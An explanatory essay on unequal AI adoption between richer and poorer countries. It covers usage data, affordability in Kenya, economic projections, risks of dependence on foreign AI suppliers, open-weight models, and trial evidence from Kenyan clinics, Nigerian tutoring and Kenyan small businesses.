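| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide that Microsoft describes as widening has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025, and are about 1.78 times as likely now. AI use is growing at nearly the same rate in both, but the South started from a lower level and is not catching up.

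Much of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, but only 66% in the South. If the South also reached 90%, and the same share of its internet users used AI as now, about 21% of its people would use AI, which would close nearly half the gap. AI companies did not cause the South's lack of internet access, although they benefit less from poorer countries because of it.

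AI use also varies widely within Africa. iAfrica reports that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 14.8% of Egyptians and 10.1% of Nigerians.

These estimates come from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion that poorer countries need more digital infrastructure. The company starts with anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. The data covers computers that run its software much better than it covers phones, which most Africans use to go online. In a 2025 online survey that DataReportal published, about 42% of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the past month, more than in any other country in the survey. Online surveys tend to reach educated people in cities, so actual use is probably between Microsoft's estimate and the survey's.

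Anthropic's figures on Claude use look far more unequal. Its September 2025 index compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population across the countries where Anthropic offers Claude. The United States' share of use was about 3.6 times its share of population, and Nigeria's was about 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was about 18 times as high in the United States. In Microsoft's data, Americans were only about three times as likely as Nigerians to use AI at all.

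The results differ partly because Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft counts how many people use AI. A programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more to Anthropic's total than a student who asks it one question a week, but Microsoft would count each as one user. Claude is also especially popular with programmers. Still, the comparison suggests that heavy use of AI, which probably brings most of the economic gains, is much more unequal than occasional use.

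### A $20 subscription in Kenya and the United States

Several AI companies charge about $20 a month for their standard paid chatbot. Using each country's output per person in 2024 as a measure of average income, the comparison goes like this:

1. Twelve months at $20 comes to $240 a year.
2. Average income in Kenya was about $2,200, so the subscription costs 10.9% of it.
3. Average income in the United States was about $86,000, so the subscription costs 0.28% of it.
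4. To take the same share of an American's income as it takes of a Kenyan's, the subscription would have to cost about $780 a month.

Output per person is not the same as typical earnings, but comparing the subscription price with wages gives a similar result. The junior labellers who worked on OpenAI's project in Nairobi had a basic salary of $170 a month. A subscription to the product they helped make would have taken 12% of that. The United Nations' target for affordable basic internet access is 2% of average income, or about $3.70 a month in Kenya.

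Companies have started to sell cheaper versions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go worldwide in January 2026, and its US price of $8 a month would be 4.4% of average income in Kenya. Free versions are good enough for many purposes. But free users get lower limits and often weaker models, so a Kenyan student and an American student may both count as AI users in Microsoft's data while using quite different products.

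### What economists expect to happen to income gaps

The most explicit projection is in *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 working paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund. They modeled the world economy using three assumptions about each group of countries: how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and how easily it can get the necessary data and technology. In the model, AI increased growth in rich countries more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access reduced the difference but were unlikely to remove it.

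The result partly follows from the model's assumptions. Poor countries have more farmers and fewer office workers, and are also assumed to be less prepared, so it would be surprising if they gained as much as rich countries. They still gain in the model, so the forecast is that the gap will widen, not that AI will make any country poorer.

Two United Nations bodies have similar worries but do not give a comparable figure. In *The Next Great Divergence*, published in December 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) warned that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. The report covers Asia and the Pacific, where UNDP also expects AI to raise economic growth. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected in 2025 that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, and noted that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for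 40% of corporate research spending. These figures indicate who will get the revenue from selling AI, but they don't measure who will gain from using it.

A UN panel gave the same general warning in July 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). But models like the IMF's are bad at predicting new uses that suit poor countries especially well. One such use was M-Pesa, a mobile money service that the British company Vodafone developed with its Kenyan affiliate. It spread quickly in Kenya because few people there had bank accounts. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households. If AI does something similar for people who have no doctor nearby, the projections will have been too pessimistic.

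### How dependence could become control

People can depend on a foreign AI company without the company controlling them. Between the middle of 2023 and the end of 2024, Nigeria's currency lost about two-thirds of its value, so anything priced in dollars became about three times as expensive for Nigerians. This hurt people who needed a foreign subscription, though no AI company had chosen to do so. A company would come closer to control if it sold its system cheaply until its customers could not work without it, and then raised the price.

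A company can also withdraw access. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, though Indian law did not require Microsoft to do so. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. These were ordinary office services, but a hospital that relied on a foreign AI model would be just as exposed to a cutoff, and a small country's courts might have less influence over Microsoft than India's do.

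Governments control the supply of chips through export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips about 120 countries, including Kenya, could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. The limits were far above what Kenya was likely to buy, so it lost little. But the US government was deciding how much computing power Kenya could have, and Kenyans had no say in setting the limits or dropping them.

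The last and less visible kind of control comes from the values developers build into a model. In Visit in Rajasthan's *Global AI race*, Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, says the Chinese model DeepSeek can answer political questions very differently from American models. A Kenyan teenager who asks about Taiwan may therefore get something close to the Chinese government's view from one chatbot and what an American company considers a balanced answer from another.

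All four risks are real, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has used AI in this way to force a poor country to change its policy. In the clearest recent case of such pressure, the United States used medicine to try to get minerals from Zambia. AI could become a similar tool once hospitals and ministries cannot easily work without it. At present, most users in poorer countries could stop using it without losing much.

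### Do open-weight models offer a way out?

Open-weight models deal with several of these risks because users can run their own copies. The developer can't take back a copy that a Kenyan university already has, or raise its price. The university can train the model further on Swahili text and keep its users' questions in Kenya.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used general benchmark scores, which may not show how well a model handles Swahili or Hausa. Even so, a country that relied on open models would give up very little in quality.

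Price is a large part of their appeal. Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, says in Coinlive's *China Surges Ahead In AI Race With DeepSeek* that Africans cannot afford expensive systems, so they have to use Meta's Llama or Chinese models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It gives several reasons, including a free chatbot that requires no credit card and promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. This estimate also needs some caution, because Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and wants Western governments to take notice.

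But DeepSeek's free chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so someone in Accra who switches to it from ChatGPT has only replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one. DeepSeek can see the messages, change the answers or close the service. To get the protection described above, a Ghanaian organisation has to download the model and run it itself.

That takes money and skilled staff. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, has a trillion parameters, and even a compressed copy takes up several hundred gigabytes. Running it quickly takes a server with several top-end chips, which can cost $300,000 or more. A government or large bank could afford this, but a village clinic could not. The chips would probably be American, so export rules would still matter.

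The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from "small AI", cheap systems for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. A model that recognises crop diseases, for example, can run on a phone. This is sensible advice for a country with little money, but it would be bad if poor countries had only small systems while rich ones used much more capable models to do research and run businesses.

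A downloaded model also becomes outdated, since it lacks information about later events. It keeps the values its developer gave it, although further training can change some of them. Countries that want better versions depend on a few companies continuing to give away models that are very expensive to make. Chinese firms do this partly to win users, and the Chinese government could decide at any time that giving models away no longer serves the country's interests. If the free releases stopped, everyone could keep the models they had, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones.

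So open-weight models make poorer countries less dependent, and give them a second power to turn to for what they still need from abroad. Having two powers to choose from is usually better than having one. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt later got the money and engineers from the Soviet Union. Egypt came to depend heavily on the Soviets, but in 1972 it was still able to send thousands of their military advisers home.

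Competition between suppliers helps only if customers can switch. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. If the United States and China each supplied technology only to countries that agreed not to use the other's, a poor country would have to choose a side and would then have little bargaining power with either.

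Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell "sovereign AI" products to governments that want more independence. Stanford HAI, a research institute, surveyed these products and found that they can increase a country's control over its data and computing, but often change the form of its dependence on foreign suppliers rather than end it. Tech Policy Press calls this "sovereignty as a service". A government that buys a complete system from one company to become independent probably becomes more tied to that company.

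Brookings, an American think tank, recommends "managed interdependence" instead. It says a government should list what it depends on at each level, from minerals to finished applications, then look for additional suppliers and insist on standards that make switching easier. The Tony Blair Institute warns that sovereignty must not become an excuse for avoiding the best AI systems. The institute gets much of its money from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. But it is right that going without AI has disadvantages too. Kenya cannot realistically build every part of an AI system, so being able to change suppliers is a more useful goal.

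### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

How much a country would lose without AI depends on how much good AI does there. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no doctor nearby to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model. The model looks for mistakes and shows a green, yellow or red light, with advice the officer can ignore.

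Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. The tool prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Officers who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI was Penda's partner in the study, so it had an interest in the result. Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean healthier patients, since many people recover from a cold whatever the clinic does.

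A stricter test followed in June 2026. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

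The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, missed diagnoses and deaths. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool made patients healthier.

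The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Michigan Public describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because treatment actually failed for slightly more patients in the AI group.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a modest improvement. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would still be worthwhile at a cost of four cents a patient.

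There is much better evidence that the tool improved the officers' decisions. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents a patient, which is more than the model cost to run, not counting the cost of setting up the system.

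The doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of cases, and the doctors thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Patients might therefore have gained more if officers had made better use of the advice.

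It is hard to know how well the tool would work elsewhere. Penda already checks its staff's work regularly, so the tool may have had fewer mistakes to catch than it would in a badly run clinic. But many rural public clinics lack the computers or reliable internet to use it. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models available at the end of 2026. The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, so oversight has to continue. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its scope.

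### Tutoring in Nigeria and business advice in Kenya

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by Martín De Simone and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring that the World Bank ran in Benin City, Nigeria, in the summer of 2024. For six weeks, several hundred pupils in their first year of senior secondary school could practise English after school with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who were not in the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

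The bank put the overall gain at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year. The comparison pupils had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of more time with a teacher and a computer. A fairer test would give both groups after-school lessons and only one group the chatbot.

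The teachers' guidance may have been essential. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey as they practised maths. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than pupils who had no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam without it, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A free chatbot on a pupil's phone is more like the ordinary chatbot in the study.

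Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that AI advice could also make some people worse off. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they followed 640 small business owners in Kenya for five months. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference to revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, and owners whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse.

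Both groups asked for a similar amount of advice. The researchers think the struggling owners asked about harder problems, for which the AI was less useful. An owner can easily judge suggested wording for an advertisement, but one who asks how to save a failing shop may follow generic advice, such as cutting prices, that makes things worse.

In Nigeria too, pupils who already had better marks gained more from the tutoring, although girls, who started behind boys, also gained more than boys did. This suggests that cheap access could increase inequality within poorer countries even while it raises average incomes. These uneven gains are also a reason not to assume that Penda's results apply to other uses. A clinical officer's training helps her recognise bad advice, while a shopkeeper in trouble may have nobody to check with.

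### Does benefit refute the charge of colonialism?

These results count against the claim that poorer countries only lose from foreign AI, but they do not refute the charge of colonialism, because colonial rule could also bring benefits. The economist Dave Donaldson found that when the British built a railway into a district of colonial India, real farm income there rose by about a sixth. India was still a colony despite this gain, because Indians could not vote out the government that decided where the tracks went.

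The critics' charge is partly about who makes the decisions, which has to be judged case by case. At Penda, Kenyans made many of them. The company chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered it any support, and it designed the tool with its software supplier. The model was instructed to follow Kenya's treatment guidelines, and Kenyan doctors judged the results. Nobody would call it colonialism if a British hospital bought the same tool on the same terms.

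OpenAI decides almost everything about the model itself, including its price, what data it is trained on, when to replace it and whether Kenya can keep using it. A hospital in Manchester would have no control over these either, but Britain has more money and could more easily find a replacement. Kenya depends on OpenAI, but the relationship would become something worse than dependence only if OpenAI or the American government threatened to cut Kenya off to get its way.

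The benefit makes such a threat more powerful, because patients could die if a clinic lost a tool that catches heart defects. Officers who rely on the tool for years may also get worse at noticing problems without it. The more a poor country benefits from foreign AI, the more carefully its government should plan for losing access.

Defenders of the industry can reasonably reply that this is true of every useful import. Kenya also depends on foreign vaccines, and few people think it should refuse them. But Kenya can often buy vaccines from several countries, and children who have already been vaccinated stay protected if a supplier stops selling. AI that runs on a company's servers stops working when the company switches it off.

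Researchers could find out how much of this dependence is necessary by repeating the Penda trial with an open-weight model on servers in Kenya. If the officers' decisions improved as much as they did with GPT-4o, Kenya could get the same benefit without needing OpenAI's continued permission.
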